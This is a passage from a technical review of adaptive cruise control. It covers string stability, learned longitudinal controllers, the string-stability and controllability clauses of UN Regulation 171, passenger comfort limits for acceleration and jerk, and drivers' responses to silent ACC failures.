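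Engineers have known how to design string-stable ACC for decades, but it is still absent from the road. In *Review of Learning-Based Longitudinal Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhou, Laval and colleagues (2021) offer three conjectures about why. Carmakers may not have made string stability a design goal, or they may have given more weight to comfort, safety and efficiency. The sensors and actuators of inexpensive cars may also not be good enough, since rough measurements force engineers to filter the commands heavily to keep the car from jerking.

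### Slow engines and brakes

A filter that smooths the commands also delays them, as a slow engine does. The worked example assumed that the car delivers each requested acceleration at once. If it responds with a lag of τ seconds instead, the ratio becomes

V / W = (k₂s + k₁) / (τs³ + s² + (k₁T + k₂)s + k₁)

The speed-matching controller, with k₂ at 0.625 and T at 1.5 seconds, remains string stable with a lag of 0.5 seconds, which Lin and colleagues gave as typical of a petrol car. It loses string stability when the lag exceeds about 0.75 seconds. With a lag of 1 second, it amplifies waves with periods between roughly 7 and 18 seconds by up to 17 percent per car, so the most amplified wave more than doubles over five cars. For waves with periods under 4.4 seconds, the lag helps because the car responds too slowly to follow them.

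Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Significance of low-level control to string stability under adaptive cruise control*, found the same pattern in the code of Openpilot, open-source software from Comma.ai that can replace the ACC commands of many ordinary cars. Its planner calculates a target 20 times a second, and a low-level controller turns this into throttle and brake commands 100 times a second. For linear planners, slow low-level control made string stability worse at low frequencies and better at high ones. They write that slow low-level control is common because engineers choose gentle settings for comfort, the engine and brakes are weak, or both.

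An early Openpilot planner shows how far a stable design can be from a stable car. It set

target speed = w + k × (actual gap − desired gap)

and calculated the desired gap from the lead vehicle's speed w instead of the car's own. If the car always travelled at exactly the target speed, the ratio would be

V / W = ((1 − kT)s + k) / (s + k)

This never exceeds 1 as long as kT is between 0 and 2, which is easy to ensure. It can exceed 1 when the car lags behind its target, and a test of the planner alone would not detect that.

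Openpilot later moved to model predictive control, with penalties for time to collision, distance, acceleration and jerk. The weights that Zhou and colleagues list strongly favour smoothness. At 20 metres per second, being 10 metres too close is penalised about as much in one planning step as a jerk of 0.22 metres per second cubed. The planner can still correct the gap because the penalty for a persistent error adds up with every step, but the weights favour a gentle correction. Slow low-level control undermined string stability with this planner too.

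Zhou and colleagues then tested their explanation on a 2019 Honda Civic. They report that the car became string stable on open roads behind a lead vehicle they did not control when they changed only the low-level settings. This suggests that ordinary hardware can allow string stability, at least in that car. They recommend fast low-level control because large traffic waves are usually slow and strong, but add that slow control can do better when the disturbance is short and small.

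Making one car more comfortable can therefore affect comfort in the cars behind, as well as traffic flow. A gentle response favours the people in the first car, but those further back may experience harder braking. A jerk limit tested on one car would miss this effect.

### Learned controllers that damp waves

A learned controller has no k₁ or k₂ to put into the condition, so its designers usually reward it for damping waves and then measure how well it damps them. *Reinforcement Learning based cooperative longitudinal control for reducing traffic oscillations* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) does this with soft actor-critic. This method adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, so that the policy keeps trying several almost equally good actions instead of settling early on one.

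The lead vehicle replayed speeds that drones had recorded on German highways. Jiang and colleagues kept only drives in congestion, with a top speed below 18 metres per second, and joined them into an 11,000-second trace. They used the first 8,000 seconds for training and the rest for testing. A simulated human driver or ACC car followed the lead vehicle, and the learning car drove behind it in third position. One version of the learning car's controller received the speed and acceleration of the car directly ahead by radio, while another received the same data from two cars ahead.

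In these simulations, the first version reduced oscillation by 15 to 36 percent and the second by 15 to 42 percent, while the human-driver model increased it by 14 to 37 percent. The ACC model also damped the waves, unlike most commercial systems on the road, but less than the learned controllers did. One likely reason it damped them is its 2-second time gap. Commercial ACC may follow at about half that distance, so outperforming this model doesn't show that a controller would outperform commercial ACC.

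Jiang and colleagues also compared their learned controller with a commercial system, using Li and colleagues' recordings of Model X. In simulation, they replayed the cars ahead and replaced the last car with their controller. They used the runs at 35 mph with a 10 mph slowdown and strong braking, at gap settings that they estimate as 1.10 and 1.45 seconds. In some of these settings, the learned controller produced less growth, less overshoot and smaller changes in acceleration than the real car, although it had never trained on these recordings. The comparison favored the learned controller, however, because it ran only in simulation and received the lead vehicle's acceleration by radio, while Model X relied on real sensors, a real motor and real brakes.

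Percentages like these apply to the waves tested and do not guarantee the same result for others. Yi, Xu and Wang, in *An integrated deep reinforcement learning-linear control strategy for longitudinal control* (2026), make this objection to most learned controllers that aim at string stability. Some earlier designs compare the speeds of leader and follower at each moment. Others sum each car's squared accelerations over a run and require the follower's total to be smaller, so the result depends on how long the run lasts. A wave with a period of 47 seconds, like the one in the last row of the table, would not complete half a cycle in the 20-second runs Lin and colleagues used for training.

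Yi and colleagues' answer is to let the learning agent tune a linear controller instead of driving the car itself. At each step:

1. The agent observes the traffic and proposes three parameters for the linear controller.
2. A separate routine checks them against the string-stability condition. If they fail, it searches for values that pass and are close to the originals.
3. The linear controller calculates the acceleration from the corrected parameters.
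4. The simulated car moves, and the agent receives a reward that combines string stability, safety, efficiency and comfort.

In simulations with recorded traffic data, a hybrid of a learning algorithm and a linear controller did better on safety, comfort and string stability than the learning algorithm alone. It also did better on safety, comfort and efficiency than simulated human drivers and a conventional cooperative ACC.

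The check can cover every setting the agent uses, which is clearly better than counting waves in a test. But the condition assumes that the parameters stay constant, and the agent can change them as it drives. In the worked example, if T jumps from 1.5 to 1.4 seconds at 20 metres per second, a gap error of 2 metres appears at once, and the car accelerates even though the lead vehicle has not changed speed. This disturbance can arise even if both values of T satisfy the condition, so a guarantee for the whole controller would also have to limit how the parameters change.

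The 100-vehicle test near Nashville, for which Jang and colleagues prepared their controllers, tried the idea on a public road. A road test includes the real engines, sensors and lane changes that simulations simplify, but its results are harder to interpret. Rush-hour traffic differs from one morning to the next, so smoother traffic on a test day could have other causes, and researchers cannot rerun the same morning without the test cars. Simulations allow that exact comparison, but only for simulated traffic.

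### The clause in UN Regulation 171

Vehicle law now also addresses string stability. UN Regulation 171 governs the approval of driver control assistance systems, which steer as well as control speed, so it does not cover ACC on its own. A July 2024 draft of its first major revision, the 01 series of amendments, included string stability among its aims; the draft is listed in the vehicle-rules database GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). The revision became binding on 26 September 2025 in the countries that apply the regulation (United Nations, 2025).

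UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024), which the UN's vehicle-regulation forum amended before adoption, defines string instability as the following vehicle amplifying a disturbance in the speed of the vehicle in front (paragraph 2.31). Paragraph 5.3.7.2.5.2 requires the system, except in an emergency manoeuvre, to restore the following distance at the next opportunity after a temporary disruption, such as a car cutting in or the lead vehicle braking. The system must do so by "implementing strategies aiming to address significant string instability".

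This duty applies only to systems that can start manoeuvres such as lane changes by themselves, or that can stop asking drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. It requires strategies but does not specify what they must achieve. Under the definition, any amplification is instability, but the requirement covers only "significant" instability, which the proposal does not define. By the derivation above, a controller that amplifies the worst wave by 0.7 percent per car and one that amplifies it by 44 percent are both unstable. The approval authority must decide where between them the instability becomes significant.

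The tests do not supply the missing limit on amplification. The string-stability requirement falls under behaviour in traffic, which the proposal assigns to the tests in paragraphs 4.3.1 and 4.3.2 of Annex 4. But the annex takes its pass and fail criteria solely from the regulation's technical requirements and the manufacturer's declarations, and the string-stability requirement contains no such limit. The preceding paragraph of the regulation asks for "stable, low-amplitude dynamics", which manufacturers demonstrate by showing that the car avoids a collision when another car cuts in, when a lead vehicle leaves the lane and when a lead vehicle brakes. A car can pass all three tests and still brake harder than the vehicle ahead.

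The braking test comes closest to measuring string stability. The car follows a target at 50 km/h with a steady time gap, and the target then brakes at up to 4 metres per second squared. Testers could compare the two vehicles' speeds over time to see whether the car slows more than the target. But if the target brakes to a standstill, both vehicles lose 50 km/h, so the size of the slowdown can't reveal any amplification. The test would be more informative if the target slowed only partially and then returned to speed, as in Li and colleagues' experiments.

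For these tests, UNECE specifies the default following distance if the car returns to one each time it starts, and otherwise the shortest distance the driver can select. A car with a long default could therefore pass without anyone testing the short setting, where waves are more likely to grow. A draft of the next series of amendments to the regulation existed by December 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025).

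## How much acceleration and jerk do passengers accept?

People at the back of a string-unstable line feel how suddenly the braking changes as well as how strong it is. Steady braking pushes them against their seat belts, and after a moment they brace against it. High jerk, a sudden change in acceleration, comes before they can brace. Horn, Rossner and colleagues (2024), in *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving*, liken very high jerk to a kick.

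Slow, repeated swings in acceleration can make people ill over a journey even when each swing feels mild. *Self-Driving like a Human driver instead of a Robocar* (Bae, Moon and colleagues, 2020) attributes motion sickness to a conflict between the movement people see and the movement their balance organs sense. A passenger looking at a phone, for example, sees a still cabin while their inner ear senses the car speeding up and slowing down.

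### How to measure a ride

ISO's *Mechanical vibration and shock* (1997), usually known as ISO 2631-1, measures vibration by its root-mean-square acceleration:

root-mean-square acceleration = √( (1/D) ∫ a_w² dt )

Here D is the duration of the ride and a_w is the acceleration after a filter that gives more weight to the frequencies people feel most. For comfort, the standard covers 0.5 to 80 hertz, or movements that repeat at least once every two seconds. The measure detects continuous shaking, but a single jolt can have little effect on the result if the rest of a long ride is smooth. ISO warns of this and, for rides with occasional shocks, recommends a second measure, such as an average over short, moving windows.

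The jerk measures introduced earlier have these formulas:

peak jerk = max |da/dt|

root-mean-square jerk = √( (1/D) ∫ (da/dt)² dt )

Peak jerk measures the worst jolt, while root-mean-square jerk measures how jerky the ride is overall. *Multi-Criteria Evaluation for Sorting Motion Planner Alternatives* (Papaioannou, Htike and colleagues, 2022) uses root-mean-square jerk as a measure of aggressive driving. Both measures are zero while braking stays constant, however hard it is. Jerk is also difficult to measure in a real car, because small errors in measured acceleration produce large spikes in the calculated jerk. Bae and colleagues therefore could not check on the road whether their test car stayed within the jerk limits they had set.

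The motion sickness dose value adds up exposure over the whole journey:

motion sickness dose value = √( ∫ a_w² dt )

This filter gives the most weight to frequencies between 0.1 and 0.5 hertz, or one swing every 2 to 10 seconds. The formula does not divide by D, so driving the same way for four times as long doubles the dose. ISO specifies the filter only for vertical motion. Lee, Lee and Moon (2025), in *Frequency Shaping-Based Control Framework for Reducing Motion Sickness in Autonomous Vehicles*, apply it to horizontal acceleration, which they say causes more sickness in cars than vertical motion does. They put the greatest sensitivity at 0.16 hertz, about one swing every six seconds.

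Published doses are not always comparable. Papaioannou and colleagues print a formula under the same name that does divide by the duration, so two hours of driving would score the same as ten minutes of the same driving. *Motion Sickness in Automated Vehicles* adds that existing knowledge leaves out vision, anticipation and the direction a passenger faces.

A car can also oscillate too slowly for either of ISO's frequency ranges. The distance-only controller in the worked example oscillates about once every 13.6 seconds, so it could miss its target gap by metres and barely raise either measure. The speed-matching controller with a 1-second lag, however, amplifies some waves with periods shorter than 10 seconds, which fall in the sickness range.

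### Two stops with the same average braking

A car travelling at 12 metres per second (43 km/h) that stops in 8 seconds brakes at an average of 1.5 metres per second squared. In an abrupt stop, the braking rises to 1.6 metres per second squared in half a second, stays there, and falls to zero in the last half second. In a gradual stop, the braking takes 2 seconds to rise and 2 seconds to fall, so it has to reach 2.0 metres per second squared to stop the car in the same time. Both stops take 48 metres.

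The table compares them. Where it limits the frequencies, it uses simple cut-offs instead of ISO's weighting curves.

| Measure | Abrupt stop | Gradual stop |
|---|---|---|
| Average braking | 1.5 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| Peak braking | 1.6 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| Root-mean-square acceleration, all frequencies | 1.53 m/s² | 1.63 m/s² |
| Root-mean-square acceleration, above 0.5 Hz | 0.15 m/s² | 0.04 m/s² |
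| Peak jerk | 3.2 m/s³ | 1.0 m/s³ |
| Root-mean-square jerk | 1.13 m/s³ | 0.71 m/s³ |
| Sickness dose, 0.1 to 0.5 Hz | 1.25 m/s^1.5 | 1.33 m/s^1.5 |

The abrupt stop scores better than the gradual one on peak braking but worse on both jerk measures. It also scores better on root-mean-square acceleration, unless the calculation excludes frequencies below 0.5 hertz. The gradual stop then scores better, because the filtered measure includes the jolts at the start and end of braking but almost none of the steady braking between them.

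The sickness doses are nearly equal, and one stop is unlikely to make anyone ill. Twenty such stops, well spaced, would multiply either dose by about 4.5 without changing the peak braking or peak jerk.

To reduce both the peak braking and the jerk, the car has to start braking earlier. With braking of at most 1.0 metre per second squared and jerk of at most 0.6 metres per second cubed, the stop takes 13.7 seconds and 82 metres. A comfortable stop therefore depends on how early the car detects that it has to slow down.

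### Where the published limits come from

De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, tested 23 university staff and students with an average age of 29. Each sat in the front half of a Toyota Yaris on a moving platform, wearing a seat belt and a neck collar, with eyes closed. The platform delivered 136 short pulses in random order, moving forwards, backwards, left or right. Peak acceleration ranged from 0.4 to 2 metres per second squared, and peak jerk from 1 to 15 metres per second cubed.

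After each pulse, participants rated their discomfort relative to an average pulse, which counted as 100. At the end, they matched their ratings to seven labels from "excellent" to "terrible".

Discomfort rose with peak acceleration for 22 of the 23 participants. For smooth forward pulses, the typical rating was "excellent" up to 0.28 metres per second squared, "good" up to 0.89, "so-so" up to 1.23, "bad" up to 1.89 and "terrible" above 2.12. The 2.12 figure is extrapolated, since no pulse exceeded 2. De Winkel and colleagues suggest 1.23 as the threshold for acceptable acceleration. The thresholds were 0.10 lower for backward pulses and 0.25 lower for sideways ones.

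Jerk had a small effect. Unexpectedly, most participants (twelve) rated pulses with higher jerk as more comfortable, while six rated them as less comfortable. But for a given peak acceleration, a pulse with higher jerk is shorter. At a peak of 1.45 metres per second squared, raising the jerk from 8 to 15 metres per second cubed shortens a smooth pulse from 1.1 to 0.6 seconds. Some participants said the sharpest pulses were too brief to bother them. De Winkel and colleagues do not rule out that higher jerk increases discomfort.

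The pulses also differed from ACC braking. Each one accelerated the seat in one direction and then equally in the other, so even a "forward" pulse included braking. Given the study's formulas and platform limits, no pulse lasted more than about 2.5 seconds, and none with a peak of 2 metres per second squared lasted more than one second. Applying the 1.23 threshold to eight seconds of braking therefore goes beyond what the experiment tested.

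De Winkel and colleagues used the same data to test ISO's vibration method. The method's measure, filtered root-mean-square acceleration, explained 24 percent of the variation in a typical participant's ratings, while a statistical model based on peak acceleration, jerk, direction and pulse shape explained 75 percent. They conclude that the method is unsuitable for the brief accelerations typical of car travel.

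Bae and colleagues compiled their limits from earlier studies. For standing passengers on public transport, they give an acceleration of 0.93 metres per second squared and a jerk of 0.6 metres per second cubed. *Toward a Comfortable Driving Experience for a Self-Driving Shuttle Bus* (Bae, Moon and Seo, 2019) uses nearly the same limits. For seated passengers in an automated car, Bae and colleagues consider about 2 metres per second squared and 0.9 metres per second cubed reasonable. They support the acceleration figure with driving tests in which 99 percent of braking fell between 0.5 and 2 metres per second squared. However, those tests show how people drive, and drivers know when they are about to brake, while passengers may not.

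The driving profiles range from public transport to "extremely aggressive", and the gentler ones take longer. On a simulated route with bends, a cautious profile took about 274 seconds and a more dynamic one 145.

Horn and colleagues tested braking on a closed track with 36 people aged 19 to 63, who rode in an automated Volkswagen Golf as it slowed for bends, a speed-limit sign and a stop sign. In one braking pattern, deceleration rose steadily to 1.0 metre per second squared. The other two patterns imitated a professional chauffeur, who released the accelerator, let the car coast for about two seconds and then braked gradually. Their decelerations peaked at 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second squared.

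All three patterns averaged more than 6 on a 7-point comfort scale. Participants ranked the gentler chauffeur pattern first significantly more often than the harder one, which some described as "sporty" or "jerky".

| Source | Passengers and motion | Acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) | Meaning of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoberock (1976), cited by de Winkel and colleagues | Public transport, forwards and backwards | 1.08–1.47 | 2.94 | Accelerations probably acceptable; higher jerk probably not |
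| Förstberg (2000), cited by de Winkel and colleagues | Trains, sideways | 0.84 / 1.18 | 0.42 / 0.6 | 20% / 50% report discomfort |
| Bae and colleagues | Standing, public transport | 0.93 | 0.6 | Limit compiled from earlier studies |
| Bae and colleagues | Seated in a car | about 2 | 0.9 | Suggested limit |
| De Winkel and colleagues | Seated, eyes closed, forward pulses | 1.23 | none found | Upper end of "so-so" |
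| Horn and colleagues | Seated, expecting to brake | 1.0 and 1.5 | 0.3–1.0 | Tested and rated comfortable |
| ISO | People exposed to vibration | none | none | Gives a method without exposure limits |

Standing passengers need lower limits because they have to keep their balance. Expectation may help explain why participants in the Golf rated braking at 1.5 metres per second squared as comfortable, while that peak would be "bad" by de Winkel and colleagues' thresholds. The people in the Golf could see the road or a display of upcoming manoeuvres, unless they were playing a phone game. The people on the platform had their eyes closed and said that not knowing what was coming was uncomfortable in itself. The studies also used different scales and movements, so expectation is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

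Comfort also depends on the direction of motion, so the train figures are a poor guide for ACC. *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* found that sideways and rotational motion affected comfort more than acceleration and braking did.

The jerk limits vary partly because they are defined differently. Horn and colleagues cite 0.53 metres per second cubed as the average threshold at which people notice a difference in jerk. Bae and colleagues' limit for standing passengers is slightly higher, while Hoberock's figure is a level of jerk that passengers are unlikely to accept.

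The thresholds also depend on how the measurements are filtered, so a jerk limit means little unless it specifies the filter. When Förstberg filtered the train measurements differently, the thresholds became 0.52 metres per second squared and 1.18 metres per second cubed.

ISO's older standard for full-speed-range ACC permits braking of up to 5 metres per second squared, but de Winkel and colleagues note that it gives no empirical basis for its limits.

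### Is discomfort a safety matter?

The clearest link between discomfort and injury is falling. High acceleration or jerk makes it hard for standing passengers to keep their balance, but people in cars sit and usually wear belts. This link therefore applies much more to shuttle buses than to ordinary ACC.

Motion sickness can affect safety if it impairs the person supervising the car. De Winkel and colleagues cite research linking it to worse performance on mental tasks, higher workload and fatigue. An ACC driver still has to steer and watch for hazards, but Lee and colleagues note that drivers are much less prone to motion sickness than passengers. The risk would increase with systems that let drivers look away from the road and then ask them to take over.

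A jolt might also distract the driver, but the comfort experiments provide little evidence of this. Horn and colleagues gave participants a phone game during half the drives but did not record their scores. Participants said the car's movements felt less intense while they played. This suggests the game distracted them from the motion, but it leaves open whether a jolt would distract a driver from the road.

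Drivers may also switch off a system they dislike. Hyundai described owners avoiding its older cruise control, which suggests this happens, though the company was promoting a replacement at the time. Switching ACC off reduces safety only if the driver then follows the car ahead less safely than the system would have.

Uncomfortable driving can also be a sign that a safety test is flawed. In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies in a simulator that did not limit jerk. The policies rarely crashed, but they exceeded even Bae and colleagues' "aggressive" limits on more than a quarter of their steps, most often the limit on sideways jerk. They avoided some collisions through abrupt, last-second manoeuvres, so their low collision rates might not carry over to real cars.

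The opposing view is that comfort is a matter of quality rather than safety. The self-driving company Motional points out that two manoeuvres can both be safe even if passengers find one more comfortable. An absolute comfort limit could be dangerous, because a car limited to a jerk of 0.9 metres per second cubed takes 5.6 seconds to reach a braking deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, which is far too slow for an emergency.

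In simulations by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, using their preferred method of enforcing limits, 1.65 percent of vehicles collided under the "aggressive" limits and 2.27 percent under the tighter "normal" ones. Without limits the figure was 0.48 percent, but some vehicles avoided collisions through manoeuvres that no passenger would accept. The rise from 1.65 to 2.27 percent is better evidence that tighter limits increase collisions, because both sets of limits reflect how people drive.

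Comfort and safety can also improve together. *Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 6.25 percent higher success rate than the best existing method in simulated roundabouts, with a 66 percent lower sickness dose. Its method changes how the car plans its path, whereas a tighter limit only reduces the controller's options.

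The evidence supports comfort limits for ordinary following, as long as the car can exceed them to avoid a collision. When everyone wears a seat belt, an occasional jolt is mainly a quality problem. Jolts matter more for safety if they are frequent enough to make the driver ill or persuade them to stop using a system that was protecting them.

### Whose comfort does a limit protect?

A limit based on a typical passenger leaves many people uncomfortable. De Winkel and colleagues calculated the 1.23 threshold from their participants' median results, using log-odds of 0.5, or a probability of about 62 percent. A typical participant would therefore still rate a pulse at the threshold as "bad" or worse about 38 percent of the time, and a sensitive participant would do so more often. In Förstberg's train study, lowering the acceleration from 1.18 to 0.84 metres per second squared reduced the share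 of people reporting discomfort from half to a fifth.

Sensitive passengers are also hard to identify in advance. In de Winkel and colleagues' experiment, height, weight, age and sex did not explain why participants disagreed about jerk, but all 23 participants were young adults, so the experiment was a weak test of age's effect. Neither this experiment nor the one in the Golf included children or anyone over 65. ISO lists age, fitness, posture, experience and expectation among the factors that may affect how people respond to vibration.

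Susceptibility to motion sickness varies widely. Before their test drives, 15 of Horn and colleagues' 36 participants said that reading or using a phone on winding roads gave them symptoms within five minutes, and 11 reported symptoms after 15 minutes in stop-and-go traffic. Horn and colleagues found no link between susceptibility and the comfort ratings, but each drive lasted four or five minutes, which may have been too short for sickness to develop.

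Bae and colleagues propose letting occupants choose their own driving profile. This helps a sensitive person travelling alone, but in a shared car the limit would have to suit the most sensitive person on board. A system that learns from its driver, like Hyundai's, adapts to the driver, who is the occupant least likely to feel sick.

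## When can a driver easily control the system?

A driver can intervene by pressing a pedal, but whether that helps depends on how soon the driver notices a problem and how much room is left by then. "Controllability" can refer to this ability to intervene in time, but the word has three meanings in work on ACC, and a car can be controllable in one sense and not in another.

### Three meanings of controllability

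In control theory, a system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. For ACC, the input is the requested acceleration, and the state consists of the gap, the car's speed and its acceleration. The request changes the acceleration, which changes the speed, which changes the gap. The formal test is to arrange these effects in a matrix and check that its determinant is not zero. For the three motion equations given earlier, with the lead vehicle at constant speed, the determinant is 1/τ³, so the system is controllable whatever the car's lag τ.

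The controllability test applies to the car's equations, so a badly trained controller has no effect on the result. The test also doesn't account for the limits of the brakes. A car that is 20 metres behind the lead vehicle and closing at 15 metres per second needs a gap of 37.5 metres to match speeds if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, so it will crash even though its equations pass the test.

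In functional safety, which deals with hazards from faulty electronics and software, controllability is the likelihood of avoiding harm. This likelihood depends on human reaction times, the size of the fault and the traffic at that moment.

In everyday use, a system is easy to control if drivers can predict what it will do next and override it with a simple, familiar action. Drivers can easily override ACC by pressing either pedal, but predicting what it will do is harder, particularly when it fails to brake.

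### How ISO 26262 rates controllability

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, sorts hazards into four controllability classes:

| Class | Meaning | Share of drivers or other road users who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | no figure |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
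| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | less than 90% |

Engineers combine the controllability class with the severity of the possible injury and how often the car is in the relevant situation. This gives a safety integrity level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. For a fault that could kill someone in an everyday driving situation, C3 leads to level D, C2 to level C and C1 to level B. An optimistic estimate of drivers' ability to control the fault therefore lowers the rigor required.

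Small experiments cannot show that a system belongs in the better controllability classes. If all 20 drivers in a test avoid harm, the true success rate could still be as low as about 86 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing a rate of at least 90 percent takes 29 drivers without a failure, and showing at least 99 percent takes 299.

A learned controller may also cause harm when nothing has broken, for instance by braking for a shadow. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers these hazards, which arise from the limits of a system working as designed.

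### What UN Regulation 171 requires

*UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024) defines controllability as a measure of the probability of avoiding harm in a hazardous condition, whether the driver, the system or something outside the car caused the condition. This is close to the functional-safety meaning. The regulation does not cover ACC on its own, but a manufacturer could use the same speed controller in a system that also steers.

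Paragraph 5.3.6 sets out the central duty that the system's actions must remain controllable for the driver, including when the system fails, reaches its design limits or switches off. The design must allow for the driver's likely reaction time in the situation, so that the driver can step in safely at any moment. When the system detects that it has passed one of its limits, it must notify the driver immediately and withdraw its help in a controllable way. Manufacturers must also prevent the system from switching rapidly between active and stand-by.

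How binding a duty is depends on its verb. "Shall" marks requirements that the system must always meet, including in every relevant test. "Shall aim to" allows for circumstances in which success is impossible or inappropriate. "Shall be designed to" marks requirements that assessors can check more easily by examining the design than by measuring performance. The duties most relevant to speed control use all three:

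| Duty | Wording |
|---|---|
| Let the driver safely override or deactivate the system at any time | shall |
| Keep acceleration and braking manageable for the driver and surrounding traffic | shall |
| Avoid a detected collision or reduce its severity | shall aim to |
| Keep the system's actions controllable, given the driver's reaction time | shall be designed to |

The rule on acceleration and braking uses the strictest verb but sets no numerical limit. It allows harder braking when safety requires it, and the next paragraph, where a limit might have gone, is marked "Reserved". For steering, the sideways jerk that the system generates, averaged over half a second, must not exceed 5 metres per second cubed. An approval authority can measure this jerk, but it has to decide for itself what "manageable" braking means.

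The regulation addresses reaction time through a "designed to" requirement, so the manufacturer describes its approach and the authority assesses the description. Because the regulation sets no common reaction time, two manufacturers could assume different ones and both win approval.

### The Joint Research Centre's studies and the 02 series

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has been studying both cars and drivers for the task force that drafts the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171* lists, among the JRC's work for 2025, tests of cars with combined steering and speed assistance in April and a study of driver monitoring in May. It also lists the outcomes of the JRC's studies of vehicle controllability and driver reactiveness, which followed at the task force's session on 29 July. An estimate of controllability needs evidence about both the car and the driver,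 because a fault that is harmless with an alert driver may be dangerous with one who reacts slowly.

Another JRC publication, *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, concerns UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves on motorways. That regulation uses models to separate accidents that a car should be able to avoid from those it could not. A similar model could supply the reaction time that Regulation 171 lacks.

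The task force was by then preparing the 02 series of amendments, which followed the revision that introduced the string-stability clause. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the proposal adds controllability requirements for complex scenarios and stronger monitoring of drivers. It also lets the system start manoeuvres by itself on more kinds of road. Norway was concerned that the extra freedom might bring these systems too close to fully automated driving. China asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The task force's chair replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies in the one before.

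The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objected more strongly. In ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), its automation specialist Frank Mütze criticises the idea that people can watch a complex machine for long periods and then intervene "in a split second". ETSC's *Briefing* adds that at junctions and roundabouts, drivers may have little or no chance to override the system unless their foot is already on the brake. The second point also applies to ACC, because its drivers don't need to keep a foot on either pedal.

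UNECE's administrative committee adopted the 02 series in June 2026 (UNECE, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). Amendments to the regulation then go through a six-month notification period, as did the earlier one that the United Nations announced in 2025. Changes to the draft were still circulating on 11 June, so the new series could not take effect before mid-December 2026. One of those changes, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, set 1 September 2029 as a date for refusing type approvals, presumably those granted under earlier versions. The task force had agreed in March to pause before starting the next phase (UNECE, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, 2026).

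### What 1.5 seconds costs

Suppose that two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second with a gap of 35 metres, as in the first example. The lead vehicle brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The ACC system stops braking without warning, and the car carries on at 20 metres per second until the driver responds. If d is the lead vehicle's deceleration and t the driver's response time, then

closing speed = d × t

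gap lost = ½ × d × t²

With a response time of 1.5 seconds, the car is closing at 4.5 metres per second and has lost 3.4 metres. It goes on losing distance until its speed matches the lead vehicle's. If the driver brakes at a constant b, which must be greater than d, the total loss is

total gap lost = ½ × d × t² × b / (b − d)

as long as the speeds match before the lead vehicle stops. The table assumes firm braking of 6 metres per second squared.

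| Response time | Closing speed when the driver brakes | Gap lost by then | Total gap lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 3.0 m/s | 1.5 m | 3.0 m |
| 1.5 s | 4.5 m/s | 3.4 m | 6.8 m |
| 2.5 s | 7.5 m/s | 9.4 m | 18.8 m |
| 3.5 s | 10.5 m/s | 18.4 m | collision |

A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond has plenty of room. But the distance lost grows with the square of the delay, and the longest response time that avoids a crash is about 3.4 seconds. Reducing T from 1.5 to 1.0 seconds shortens the initial gap to 25 metres and lowers this limit to 2.9 seconds. With the original gap, the limit is 2.6 seconds if the lead vehicle brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

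Regulation 171 defines a "risk of imminent collision" as a situation in which braking at less than 5 metres per second squared can no longer prevent a collision. In this example, that risk arises 3.1 seconds after the lead vehicle starts to brake. A driver who has noticed nothing by then has to brake harder than most people ever do in normal traffic.

### How drivers respond when ACC fails silently

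*How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2019) simulated almost exactly this failure in a moving driving simulator in Gothenburg. The 49 drivers followed a van at 100 km/h with a time gap of 2.5 seconds. In the first drive they used plain cruise control, which holds a speed and never reacts to traffic, so they had to brake for the van themselves. In the second drive they used ACC. The van braked six times in each drive, and in the second drive the ACC did not respond the third and sixth times.

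Drivers braked significantly later when ACC failed than with plain cruise control, and their response times varied more. They responded sooner when the van braked harder. They also responded faster to the second ACC failure than to the first, which suggests that they had stopped assuming the system would brake.

Afterwards, 27 of the drivers said they first became alert to the problem when the ACC did not handle the situation as expected, for example when it did not brake. Another 12 noticed that the gap had become too small. Nine never noticed that the system had failed.

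Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues explain the delay with a model in which evidence builds up until the driver brakes. The evidence comes from looming, the growth of the lead vehicle's image as the car approaches it, which is roughly the closing speed divided by the gap:

rate of build-up = k × (actual looming − expected looming) − m + random noise

The driver brakes when the total reaches 1. The study tested two explanations for the late braking with ACC. The first is that drivers expect the looming that a working ACC would produce, and respond only to the excess. The second is that supervising the system makes them less alert, which lowers k. The second explanation fitted the response times somewhat better, but it also predicted that the extra delay would clearly shrink as the van braked harder, which the experiment did not confirm. Most of the drivers' own accounts support the first explanation.

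Looming added up over time equals the logarithm of the ratio of the starting gap to the current gap, so the fitted values can be converted into the share of the gap that drivers lose before braking. Without the noise, the values for plain cruise control (k = 4.8, m = 0.025) imply that drivers brake after losing about a fifth of the gap. With the lower k of 1.6 for ACC, they brake later, after losing about half.

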